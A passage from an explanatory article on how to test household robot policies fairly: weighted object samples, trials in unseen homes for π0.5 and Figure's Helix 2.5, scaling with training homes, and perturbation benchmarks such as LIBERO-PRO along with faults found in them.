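- **Shape:** flat, thin, tall and narrow, hollow, or with a handle.
- **Material:** rigid, soft, slippery, transparent or reflective.
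- **Category:** new examples of a familiar kind, or a kind absent from the robot data. Deciding this requires a search of the training data, as described earlier.

Every important feature should appear in several objects, because otherwise one awkward bottle could determine the score for all bottles. Not every combination of features needs its own group.

If the tester samples rare groups more heavily than they occur in homes, the overall score needs weighting. Suppose the list has this composition, and the tester tries 20 objects from each group:

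| Group | Share of objects in homes | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid, familiar kind | 60% | 90% |
| Rigid, unseen kind | 25% | 70% |
| Soft or slippery | 15% | 30% |

The plain average is 63%, but the estimate for homes is 0.6 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% + 0.15 × 30% = 76%. The tester should also publish the separate scores, because readers can't see the lower scores on soft and slippery objects from the 76% alone. If people use some objects much more often than others, it would be better to weight objects by use than to count each one once.

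Finally, someone other than the developers should draw the sample and keep it secret until the test. Outside evaluation of a finished policy partly meets this standard. Cui and colleagues sent their policies to Hello Robot, UCLA and the research institute Ai2, which got broadly similar results to theirs. This is reassuring about the original tests, but the evaluators followed the developers' procedure, and all three organisations had staff or students among the paper's authors. RoboArena's blind evaluators are more independent. The outsider should also choose the other objects on the counter, because a developer could make almost any item easy to recognise by surrounding it with things that look nothing like it.

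## Testing in unseen homes

A robot that can pick up every object in a house may still fail to tidy the living room, because a new home changes where it has to look, stand and walk. When making a bed with clear floor on both sides, for example, the robot can pull up one corner of the duvet, then walk round and pull up the other. If the bed is against a wall, the robot has to reach across from the open side and may need to move the pillows first. It has to bend further for a lower bed, and a wardrobe close to the bed may leave it no room to turn.

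Searching also gets harder. Figure's *Helix Tidies the Living Room* describes a living room as constantly changing, with objects scattered unpredictably and only narrow paths between furniture. A robot that can't see the last toy has to decide where to look, and it may keep checking the same corner if it can't remember where it has looked. Black and colleagues say π0.5 has a fairly modest memory, and that more would help with tasks that involve several rooms or remembering where things are kept. They also saw the robot's arm block its view of a spill it was supposed to wipe, and saw the robot open and close a drawer several times while putting things away.

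Whether a robot can reach an object depends on where it stops. In *LocoManiLab*, a set of household tests for humanoid robots, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that opening a drawer involves approaching the handle, finding a suitable stance and keeping contact while pulling. A robot can navigate to the drawer and still be badly placed to reach the handle. An observer could easily record this as a failed grasp, so a tester should note where the robot was standing when it failed. Measurements of each home, including the height of the beds and counters and the width of the narrowest path, also help explain a low score there.

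### The π0.5 home tests

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in twelve rooms that were not in its training data: a kitchen and a bedroom in each of three real homes, three mock kitchens and three mock bedrooms. In the real homes, the robot had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. They ran ten trials of each chore in each home, about 90 in all, and gave partial credit. For example, the drawer chore earned one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer. They report consistent success on all three chores in every home.

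The researchers compared versions of the model in the mock rooms and added a fourth chore, making a bed. Each version normally had 40 trials, ten per chore. They used the same items for every version in a comparison and alternated between versions so that changes in conditions, such as daylight, would affect them all.

The researchers excluded trials that they had cancelled because of robot failures, "time limitations or other causes", which could have raised the results. Excluding a trial because a motor broke is reasonable when measuring how good the policy is. But any trials that ran out of time because the robot was struggling should have counted as poor results.

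The experiment with 3 to 104 training locations, described earlier, also used these four chores. Training the whole model from scratch for each number of locations would have taken too much compute, so Black and colleagues first trained a model without mobile-robot data, then trained a separate version of it on the data from each set of locations. Every version got the same total amount of mobile-robot data, so the 3-location version had far more from each home. Average performance on the chores generally rose with the number of locations, an improvement that must have come from the variety of the data.

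Removing the training data from other robots, whether collected in homes or laboratories, significantly reduced performance on the chores in new rooms. Removing the web data made no significant difference overall, although that data had clearly mattered for choosing unseen objects. These chores seem to depend more on movement skills than on knowing what things are called.

The researchers also replaced the part of the model that chooses the next step. The robot did slightly worse when an expert human chose the steps than when π0.5 did, and worst when GPT-4 chose from a list of common steps. π0.5's choice of steps therefore did not limit it much on these four chores. The human is an imperfect benchmark, though, because the robot may lack the movement skills to carry out a sensible instruction well.

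### A control trained on the test homes

If the 104-location version had scored 70% in the test homes, a reader couldn't tell whether it lost the other 30% because the rooms were unfamiliar or because of a problem that would occur anywhere, such as a weak gripper. Comparing the score with performance in the training homes helps only a little, because the test homes might be harder for reasons other than being unfamiliar.

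Black and colleagues dealt with this by training a test-home control, a comparison model whose training data included the test homes. The robot, rooms and chores stay the same, so any difference between the two models is a fairly direct measure of what it costs the robot not to have seen those homes. These invented results illustrate the advantage:

| | Policy in its training homes | Policy in the test homes | Control in the test homes |
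|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Example 2 | 90% | 70% | 90% |

The generalisation gap is 20 points in both examples. In the first, training on data from the test homes would not have helped, so those homes are probably just harder. In the second, it would have closed the whole gap, so the problem was that the homes were new.

In the actual test, the 104-location version performed about as well as the control. This is stronger evidence of transfer to new homes than a high success rate alone. A developer can get a high success rate by choosing easy homes, but easy homes would also raise the control's score.

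Two more models were trained without the data from other robots and the web, one on mobile-robot data from the test homes and the other on mobile-robot data from the 104 locations. Both did significantly worse, so even training in the test homes did not make up for the missing data.

The 104-location version tied with the control, but with 40 trials each, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. If scores on individual trials had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points either way. A control is also easy to match if its data from the test homes is scarce or poor, so a developer who uses one should report how much of this data it had.

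Both models may also have had the same limitations. If neither could open a stiff drawer, for example, they would score the same on it. The control doesn't test unfamiliar chores either, since both models had trained on all four. The test homes in this comparison were mock rooms. The three real homes had no control, so extending the result to them relies on the broad agreement between mock and real scores.

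### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

In September 2026, the robot maker Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in ten times as many real homes. Its humanoid, Figure 03, had to tidy toys in a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was "doing tasks without any new training". His post linked to a detailed write-up. Park (2026) summarizes its method and counts in Korean in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

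Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random weights, first on Index, its collection of recordings of human activity, and then separately for each chore on data collected in places other than the test homes. The robot had already been trained to fold towels and make beds, so the test was whether it could do so in a new home with new towels and bedding. Each chore had its own checkpoint, which stayed the same in all 30 homes. Figure says it did not use test results to choose these checkpoints.

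The company obtained the test toys, towels and bedding in advance. An AI model checked whether any of them appeared in the training data for the chores, and people reviewed its findings. The trials used each home's own sofas, beds and folding surfaces. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels without arranging them, or messed up the bed.

Figure gave no partial credit in its main results. It also set time limits of a minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial stopped and counted as a failure. This scoring is stricter than that used for π0.5, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

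To measure the effect of Index, Figure ran a second policy with the same design and the same chore data but no pretraining:

| Chore | Needed for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
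| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Some reports give the overall result without Index as 9%. Park points out that Figure's text has 9% but its chart has 8%, which matches the counts.

Pretraining on human activity clearly made a large difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that difference is specific to new homes. The policy without Index had to learn everything from the chore data, and it may have folded towels badly even in the places where Figure collected that data. Testing both policies in those places as well would separate a general improvement in skill from an improvement in transfer. The policy without Index was also a weak baseline, since most current policies start from a pretrained vision and language model, as Figure's previous model, Helix 02, did.

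A second comparison comes closer to a test-home control. Tencent Tech's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained for the same chore on data from the site where it was tested. Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often across the 30 new homes after training on half as much chore data. This is encouraging, but the two models had different pretraining, and Helix 02's single site may have been easier or harder than the rented homes. A cleaner control would be to train Helix 2.5 on data from some of the 30 homes and test it there.

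Index itself could contain similar scenes. Tencent Tech adds that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, so the dataset wasn't built mainly around them, but a small share of a very large dataset can still include many hours of practice. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, says that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's recordings would be more than 900 hours. The check on test objects covered only the chore data, so some of the same products may also appear in Index. As argued earlier, this kind of overlap is legitimate if it would help just as much in a buyer's home.

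ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind. Blinding is good practice, but it probably had limited effect here. One policy succeeded nearly seven times as often as the other, so anyone who watched a few trials of each could probably have guessed which was which. The strict rules for success are a better protection against biased scoring.

Figure also released about four hours of video. Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one clip in which the robot fails to grasp the last object on the floor, then tries again from another angle, and another in which it takes more than five minutes to fold four towels. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours, so the video must leave out some trials. It shows how the robot moves and recovers from mistakes, but how often the robot succeeds has to be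 judged from the trial counts.

### The argument over 56%

Two people who work on competing robots criticised the results almost at once. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports both objections.

Tony Zhao, co-founder and chief executive of Sunday Robotics, focused on the 183 failures. Zhao defined useful work as generalisation plus reliability. GeekPark adds that a household robot may handle fragile things near children and pets, so its owner needs to be able to leave it unsupervised, which isn't possible if it only sometimes finishes the job.

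Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoid robots, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but argued that they show imitation learning can't generalise. He counts a system as generalising only if it still works when moved to a new place, and works every time, so a robot that fails in 44% of trials falls far short.

Zhao's objection is right for a buyer, because if the robot makes the bed properly two times in three, someone has to check it every day. Sunday has reported a much higher success rate at folding clothes, 99.1% (778 of 785 attempts). But as GeekPark notes, each of Sunday's attempts involved a single garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket.

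Ensslen's definition combines reliability with transfer to new homes, which a test should measure separately. Suppose a robot succeeds in 56% of trials both in homes it has trained in and in new ones. It is unreliable, but moving it to a new home hasn't lowered its success rate. We therefore can't tell from a 56% success rate in new homes alone whether the robot failed because the homes were new. Nor can we conclude that imitation learning is a dead end. Both of Figure's policies learned the chores by imitation, and broader training data raised success in the same homes from 8% to 56%. Ensslen could still be right that more data won't raise it to 99%.

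To its credit, Figure published its failures along with the rules for counting them, and it tested whole chores that require walking, bending and using both hands. GeekPark reports successes in all 30 homes. According to Tencent Tech, Figure says that Helix 2.5 does not solve the general problem of humanoid robots.

The choice of homes is a more serious concern than the arguments about definitions. Figure rented all 30 in the Bay Area and brought its own toys, towels and bedding, so the robot never had to deal with a real family's clutter. GeekPark's reporter thought the homes still looked like well-lit show flats. The totals also don't show whether the failures were spread evenly or concentrated in a few homes. The result supports a claim about tidy Bay Area rentals with suitable objects, which is narrower than "any home" but much broader than one laboratory.

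### HomeBody and what one kitchen can show

GeekPark suggests that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 have changed what some engineers expect from generalisation, because these models can try an action, observe the result and correct their mistakes. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a humanoid system built around that ability. The system uses OpenAI's Astra model instead of a VLA. Astra chooses actions from the camera images and calls ready-made skills for navigating, picking up, placing and opening drawers. After each skill, the system reports the result so that Astra can retry or change the plan.

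The robot explored an unfamiliar kitchen before doing any chores there. Astra chose where the robot went, and the system collected video, depth images and laser scans, which Astra then used to build a simulated copy of the room. In one chore, a person asked the robot to fetch some medicine and throw out a carton that had gone bad. The medicine was out of sight in a drawer, which the system identified from images it had stored while exploring. The robot hooked the handle with its right hand and walked backwards to open the drawer. Later it threw away the carton with its left hand. In the other chore, it gathered coffee bags in one place and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and orange juice.

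This design handles some of the difficulties of a new home differently from Helix 2.5. The stored map includes objects that are out of sight, and Astra can work out a new order of steps when the layout changes. Testers can also identify what went wrong more easily, because a missing object on the map, a bad decision and a failed grasp occur in different parts of the system. The main limitation is the list of skills, none of which would let the robot fold a towel or make a bed.

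Huh and colleagues say that the system needed no training data from the kitchen and no further learning. But it collected data there before the chores began, so this isn't zero-shot transfer under the strict definition. That is hardly a flaw in a product, since many owners would happily let a new robot look round for a while, as they already let robot vacuum cleaners map a flat on their first run. A report should still say that the robot explored first and for how long, because Figure's robot had no chance to do so. It should also say whether anyone adjusted the skills or the prompt during earlier visits to the kitchen.

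A video of success in one kitchen shows that the system can do the job, which was worth establishing for a humanoid with no VLA. It gives hardly any information about how often. If a robot succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 20% and n = 10, the chance of at least one success is 89%. A team whose robot usually fails could therefore expect to film a success within a day or so. Even 100 successes in a row in the same kitchen would be evidence about that kitchen only. To estimate how well the system works in new homes, Huh and colleagues would have to test it in more of them and report every attempt.

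### When the task changes along with the home

LocoManiLab is a warning about how badly robots can do when a test changes more than the home. Wang and colleagues trained twelve policies on simulated household tasks for a humanoid and then tested them in three ways: on the tasks they had trained on, on new tasks in familiar scenes, and on new tasks in new scenes. These are the average success rates of the four best policies overall:

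| Policy | Familiar tasks, familiar scenes | New tasks, familiar scenes | New tasks, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 80.2% | 25.2% | 8.2% |
| DM0.5 | 77.9% | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| π0.5 | 67.7% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 68.2% | 11.5% | 6.4% |

None of the twelve humanoid policies succeeded more than 15.5% of the time in new scenes, but most of the drop came earlier, when they were given new tasks in familiar scenes. Those tasks cut π0.5's success rate by 54 points, and adding new scenes cut it by less than two more. XR-1 lost another 17 points in new scenes, so the effect of the scene may differ between policies.

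Wang and colleagues did not test familiar tasks in new scenes, as Physical Intelligence and Figure did. This combination matters most to someone who wants a robot to do ordinary chores in their own home. Wang and colleagues clearly state that their split changes tasks and scenes together. They could add the missing test by running the trained tasks in the held-out scenes wherever the furniture allows.

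The new-scene results also come from only 11 tasks, with ten trials each. DM0.5's 15.5% is 17 successes in 110 trials, and XR-1's 8.2% is nine. DM0.5 succeeded only on the five longer tasks, which combine several skills. It failed every trial of the six short ones, even though it was much better at short tasks in familiar scenes. Wang and colleagues suggest that demonstrations of longer tasks expose a policy to more varied viewpoints and positions. With so few tasks, the six short ones may also just have happened to be hard.

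The test does have strengths. Each policy had one training run, and Wang and colleagues tested the final version instead of picking the checkpoint with the best score. They also compared three policies on three matching tasks in simulation and on a real robot, and the policies ranked similarly in both. Success rates are harder to transfer from simulation to the real robot, because the rooms and the criteria for success differed.

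Limited variety in training may be another reason for the low scores. The suite has 13 scenes, some of them held out. When people recorded the simulated demonstrations, the robot and objects started within a few centimetres of the same positions each time. The version of π0.5 that matched its test-home control had learned from 104 locations.

### How success grows with the number of training homes

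Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the effect of variety more precisely. They trained policies with different numbers of environments and objects and tested them on new ones, with a score between 0 and 1. The shortfall from a perfect score approximately followed a power law:

1 − score = β × X^α

Here X is the number of training environments, objects, or environment-object pairs, β is a positive constant and α is a negative one. When Lin and colleagues varied only the number of demonstrations, they found no clear power law. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore usually visit more homes and record fewer demonstrations in each, at least once there are enough per home for the robot to learn the chore.

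Under a power law, each further improvement also takes more homes than the last. Doubling the number of homes multiplies the shortfall by 2^α. If α were −0.5, halving the shortfall would take four times as many homes, so a developer who reached 80% with 100 homes would need 400 for 90% and 1,600 for 95%. Starting from 56% in new homes, reaching the reliability that Zhao asks for by adding homes alone could take many more of them.

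Lin and colleagues used their own curve to predict that one task, arranging a computer mouse, would need 1,191 environment-object pairs to reach a score of 0.99. This gives a useful sense of scale, but they fitted the curve to only six data points. That was too few to estimate a minimum gap between the score and a perfect score, so they left one out. Such a gap seems likely in practice. If 5% of all attempts fail because the gripper can't hold a heavy object, training in more homes won't raise the success rate above 95%.

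The π0.5 results also support this, since performance rose with the number of locations while the amount of data stayed constant. More demonstrations in the same places can also help, but mainly in those places. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations per task from 10 to 50, GR00T N1.7's success on short tasks rose from 33.0% to 69.8%. On longer tasks, its improvement levelled off after 30 demonstrations. They tested it on the same tasks and scenes it had trained on, so these results don't show whether more demonstrations would help in new homes.

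Figure claims to have found a scaling law for transfer from human recordings to a humanoid robot. It trained four models of the same size on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest, and kept the chore data the same. Each doubling of the Index data reduced the model's error in predicting the robot's next movement. Figure used the models trained on less data to predict the error of the one trained on the most, and was off by 0.54% of the total change in error.

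That forecast of prediction error is impressively accurate, but prediction error does not measure success in a home. An error in mid-air may do no harm, even if it is larger than one that would make the robot drop a towel. Figure has reported only two success rates in real homes, 8% without Index data and 56% with it. Running all four models in the same rented homes would show whether success improves as steadily as prediction does.

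## Changing one thing at a time to expose memorised behaviour

If a bottle is always in roughly the same place, a robot can put it in a basket by repeating a movement from its training, without locating the bottle. The robot will score highly until someone moves the bottle. A perturbation test can detect this by changing only the bottle's position.

### Why a random held-out sample misses replay

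Suppose a mug can start anywhere along a 4-centimetre line, and two policies learn from 50 demonstrations with random starting points. Policy A finds the mug in the camera image and reaches for it. Policy B picks the demonstration that looks most similar to the current image and repeats its movements, which works if the mug is within a centimetre of its position in that demonstration.

If the tester draws new starting points from the same line, the chance that no demonstration is close enough is less than one in a million, even at the ends of the line. Both policies will score about 100%, and more trials of the same kind won't show the difference between them. If the tester moves the mug 10 centimetres past the end of the line, policy A may still pick it up, but policy B will close its gripper on empty space.

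Some real policies seem to work much like policy B. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) proposes that diffusion policies, a common type of imitation-learned policy, in effect find the training image closest to the current one and output the movements recorded with it. Even when the input was a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy produced a sequence of movements from its training data. The paper argues that this memorisation is useful because the robot can react to what it sees without generating new movements. That is true as long as the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet.

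### LIBERO

LIBERO, released in 2023, is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects, mostly on a tabletop. Typical instructions are "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" and "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Most papers report results on four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), each with ten tasks and 50 trials per task.

Developers usually train on demonstrations of the same 40 tasks they test on, although these names suggest a test of generalisation. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) explains that each suite differs from a separate set of 90 LIBERO tasks in one way: the arrangement of the objects, the objects themselves, the goals, or how the tasks combine.

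Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's tests use the same instruction, surroundings, objects and rule for success as its training. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little to notice by eye. LIBERO therefore holds out only trials, the weakest option in the earlier table of held-out units.

Replay alone does surprisingly well under these conditions. In *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, Wang (2026) found that playing back the nearest demonstration, without using the camera to correct the movement, succeeded in 70% of LIBERO trials. Wang's system, which blends many stored demonstrations and corrects the result, succeeded in 92%. Its success rate fell to 80% when Wang moved every object 3 centimetres, and to 54% at 6 centimetres.

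LIBERO doesn't require a large model either. In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) trained a policy with 0.54 million parameters, about 1/7,700 the size of π0.5. It can't read instructions and instead receives a number from 1 to 40 identifying the task. It succeeded in 95.1% of trials, compared with a reported 97.5% for π0.5. Sendai and colleagues conclude that gains above about 97% on LIBERO are unlikely to measure the abilities that people build large models for, which seems right. They also argue that a tiny policy may be all a robot needs if its tasks are fixed, but objects in a home would still move even if the tasks stayed the same.

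### What happened when the objects moved

In the salad dressing task, Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, and the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the gripper still closed where the dressing usually stood. In another scene, the policy could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when given a single instruction to do both.

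LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. With the objects in new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials on the Goal suite, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. All three had scored above 90% on standard LIBERO.

Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, give the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard results alongside those of their own policy. Averaged over the four suites, they are:

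| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects | 93% | 91% | 96% | 72% |
| Wording | 97% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% | 86% |
| Position of objects | 0% | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Overall | 52% | 44% | 53% | 72% |

The near-zero scores for a changed task are unreliable because of a fault described below, but the fault doesn't affect the position scores.

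The overall score is also misleading, because OpenVLA got 52% without passing a single test in which the objects moved or the task changed. A model can often pass the appearance and wording tests by replaying memorised movements, as with the differently coloured plates discussed earlier. A report should therefore give the results for each kind of change separately.

The position test makes objects trade places, so another object stands where the target used to be. LIBERO-PRO also has a gentler test that moves only the target, by a fixed distance. Singh and Kanjilal ran it with 200 trials per distance and got these results along one axis of the table:

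| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 98% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm, reachable objects only | 0% | 83% |

A gripper that went to the old position would probably miss an object 14 centimetres away, so π0.5 must be adjusting its movements somewhat. "Memorisation" therefore oversimplifies its behaviour, even though its success rate falls steeply with distance.

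The cause of the failures is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues attributed them to memorisation, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a later benchmark from an overlapping team, acknowledges that such failures alone do not establish this. A policy might locate the bottle correctly but never have learned to reach that part of the table. This would look the same to the robot's owner but require a different fix from the developer.

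Singh and Kanjilal tested more directly whether RageVLA replays movements from training. The model first lists the objects and their positions, then chooses its movements using the list, the camera images and the instruction. They shuffled the positions on the list but left the images and the original layout unchanged. A policy that replayed training movements would still have succeeded, but RageVLA's success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This is strong evidence that it acts on the positions it perceives. The same test would be harder to run on most VLAs, which don't produce such a list.

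### Progress by late 2026

LIBERO-Plus, also from October 2025, has 10,030 variants of LIBERO's tasks in seven categories, normally with one trial each. OpenVLA scored 15.6% on it, and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version, scored 69.6%. Several policies from 2026 have reached about 80% without training on the variants:

- *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5%, compared with 99.0% on standard LIBERO.
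- Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, measured 80.0% for a policy called ABot-M0.
- Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, report 79.5%.
- Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMemVLA*, report 78.4%.

The improvement varies a great deal between categories:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Libra-VLA | SimpleMemVLA | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 88.7% | 97.9% | 96.4% | 94.9% |
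| Background | 93.3% | 93.4% | 96.8% | 94.1% |
| Sensor noise | 75.8% | 86.3% | 74.2% | 90.2% |
| Instruction | 79.5% | 92.7% | 68.6% | 83.9% |
| Layout of objects | 74.2% | 77.5% | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4% | 68.9% | 76.9% | 65.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 31.9% | 48.8% | 68.4% | 60.8% |

The newer policies perform well when the lighting or background changes. They do much better than OpenVLA-OFT when the robot starts in an unusual position, though they still fail in about a third to a half of those trials. The layout scores have hardly improved.

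Only 1,525 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants change the layout, so a policy can score 80% and still have the problem that LIBERO-PRO found. Sendai and colleagues' tiny policies, which can't read instructions, scored between 46% and 56% on a sample of LIBERO-Plus variants, and that range is a more useful baseline than zero for judging the newer scores.

Averages also hide how much success drops on harder variants. SimpleMemVLA's success rate fell from 90.5% at the first of five difficulty levels to 56.3% at the fifth. *Leap-VLA* (2026), which scored 69.2% overall, fell from 80.4% to 53.3%.

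*Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark sets these levels by how many of four reference policies solved each variant, so they don't measure the size of the change. All four solved the level 1 variants and none solved the level 5 variants, so SimpleMemVLA can do more than half of the variants that no reference policy solved. Some of these variants may not be especially hard, though. If each reference policy had a single attempt and a 50% chance of success, all four would fail about 6% of the time by chance.

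LIBERO-Pro2.0, released in October 2026, also disturbs the scene while the robot is acting. It has 22 changes made before the trial and 20 made during it, such as moving an object or its destination, putting an obstacle in the way, or delaying the robot's movements. In tests of 17 policies on eight tasks, success fell by an average of 26.5 points with changes during the trial and, according to the published scores, by 32 points with changes beforehand. The two sets contain different changes, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that disturbances during a task are generally easier to handle.

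The effect of a change can depend on when it is made. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the destination moved before the start, but only 29.2% when it moved during the task. When the camera changed instead, the policy succeeded in 6.3% of trials if the change came before the start and 60.8% if it came during the task. A tester therefore can't use the score for an early change to predict the score for a late one. The difference may be because a robot must abandon a movement halfway when the destination moves during the task, whereas a late camera change comes after it has done part of the job.

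Programs that don't learn movements from demonstrations may do better. Singh and Kanjilal describe ASPIRE, in which a general-purpose language model writes and debugs a robot program for each task. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE came close to full success on LIBERO-PRO's position and task changes. But it first practises each task on other layouts, and it uses depth measurements and object outlines that most VLAs don't receive. In one comparison, the two most successful language models needed roughly an hour and $12 to $18 per task.

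### Checking that the policy uses the instruction

A nonsense-instruction test replaces the instruction with meaningless text and leaves the scene unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues changed the salad dressing instruction to "xxx" or a string of random letters, the robot made nearly the same movements and still went for the dressing. The policy had never learned to ask for clarification, but its behaviour shows that it hardly depended on the instruction.

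The robot should be tested in a scene where it has learned several tasks, as in the Bridge V2 tests. If it has practised k tasks there equally often, a policy that ignores the instruction should complete the requested one in about 1/k of trials. Success well above that rate under nonsense instructions suggests that something other than the instruction is revealing the intended task.

Sendai and colleagues ran a similar check by giving their policy the wrong task numbers. When they gave each task the number of another task in its suite, success fell from 96.75% to 6.5%. They then gave all ten tasks in each suite the first task's number, so a policy that relied only on the number would succeed 10% of the time. Their policy succeeded about 10% of the time on Spatial, Goal and Long, but 36% on Object, where the scenes look more distinctive.

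The kind of nonsense used in place of an instruction also affects the score. Parekh and colleagues argue that a robust model should keep working after a plausible change, such as a paraphrase, and fall to chance after an unrealistic one. All four of their models stayed above chance with nonsense words. One model scored 56.7% on the easiest level with random words, but 36.3% with the words completely masked. The length of the nonsense text may have given the models a clue, so a tester should vary the length and include a blank instruction.

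Passing a paraphrase test is limited evidence that a robot understands instructions. When Wang substituted different verbs, Wang's memory-based system lost only 5.5 points, while SmolVLA, a small VLA, lost 28. But the memory-based system can handle only paraphrases close to its 40 stored instructions and can't follow a new one. A better check is to give the robot a different valid instruction in the same scene and see whether it does the new task. LIBERO-PRO's task changes should have provided this check.

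### Faults in the tests

Many published LIBERO-PRO results may not have included that check. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark puts the new instruction inside each task file, but the program that loads the task takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. The usual testing software passes that old instruction to the policy. A robot that follows it fails, because the scoring rule checks for the new task. The rewording test has the same fault, so a tester could report success with new wording that the policy never received.

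Singh and Kanjilal cite figures from an online discussion thread for an independent test of π0.5 with both the old and the correct instructions. With the correct instructions, its average on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26%, and it reached 53% on the Spatial suite. Its score on reworded instructions stayed at 96%, so π0.5 does cope with rewording. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instructions produced each leaderboard entry, and they did not repeat the test. But the tester's overall result with the old instructions was 54%, very close to the leaderboard's 53%.

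The claim that these models almost completely fail when the task changes is therefore too strong, at least for π0.5. The position result is better supported. The independent tester got 27%, Singh and Kanjilal got 19.5% in their own run on the Object suite, and the leaderboard average is 21%.

Some LIBERO-PRO trials are impossible to complete. Moving the target 35 centimetres along one axis puts it out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. A shift along the other axis leaves the basket off the table in four of the ten. With the 35-centimetre shift along the first axis, RageVLA succeeded in 44.5% of all trials and 83% of the possible ones. Evaluators should complete each variant at least once, by hand or with a script, before attributing failures to the policy.

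A tight time limit can also favour robots that replay demonstrations. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) notes that a widely used version of LIBERO sets its limits just above the length of the longest demonstration, with as few as 15 spare steps on the Long suite. A robot that misses an object and tries again may run out of time. The paper's own tests use limits twice as long.

Yin and colleagues report that the official instructions in LIBERO-Plus have tags attached that describe the perturbation. If a tester gives the model these instructions unedited, a test meant to change only the lighting also changes the instruction.

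Errors can also arise when testers record the results. Ma and colleagues found duplicate results for 101 LIBERO-Plus tasks in their own output files, and for three of them one file recorded a success and the other a failure. They kept the most recent file in each case. The overall success rate would be 80.01% if all three counted as failures and 80.04% if all three counted as successes, so the conflict hardly affects it. But the conflict would have been hard to spot without a record for every variant, and a larger one could have changed the result. Each variant was also tried only once, so the test can't show whether the robot would succeed on it again.

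Most of these faults are easy to check for. A tester can save the exact instruction the policy receives, watch some of the failures, and run the unchanged tasks through the same software. π0.5 solved all 200 unchanged trials in Singh and Kanjilal's set-up, so their software probably did not cause its later failures. The LIBERO-Pro2.0 researchers reviewed their variants in six rounds, with more than 82 hours of video, and corrected or removed the invalid ones.

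### Training on the perturbations

Perturbation tests show less if developers train on the perturbations. If the mug in the earlier example now starts anywhere along a 20-centimetre line in both training and testing, policy B can succeed again once it has enough demonstrations. The robot can then handle a wider range of positions, but the test has become another random held-out sample and can no longer show what the robot does outside that range.

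Results on two benchmarks show how narrow the gain can be. One version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the four standard LIBERO suites, and another also trained on LIBERO-Plus data:

| Test | Standard training | With LIBERO-Plus data |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.9% | 79.6% |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes before the trial | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes during the trial | 64.3% | 63.8% |

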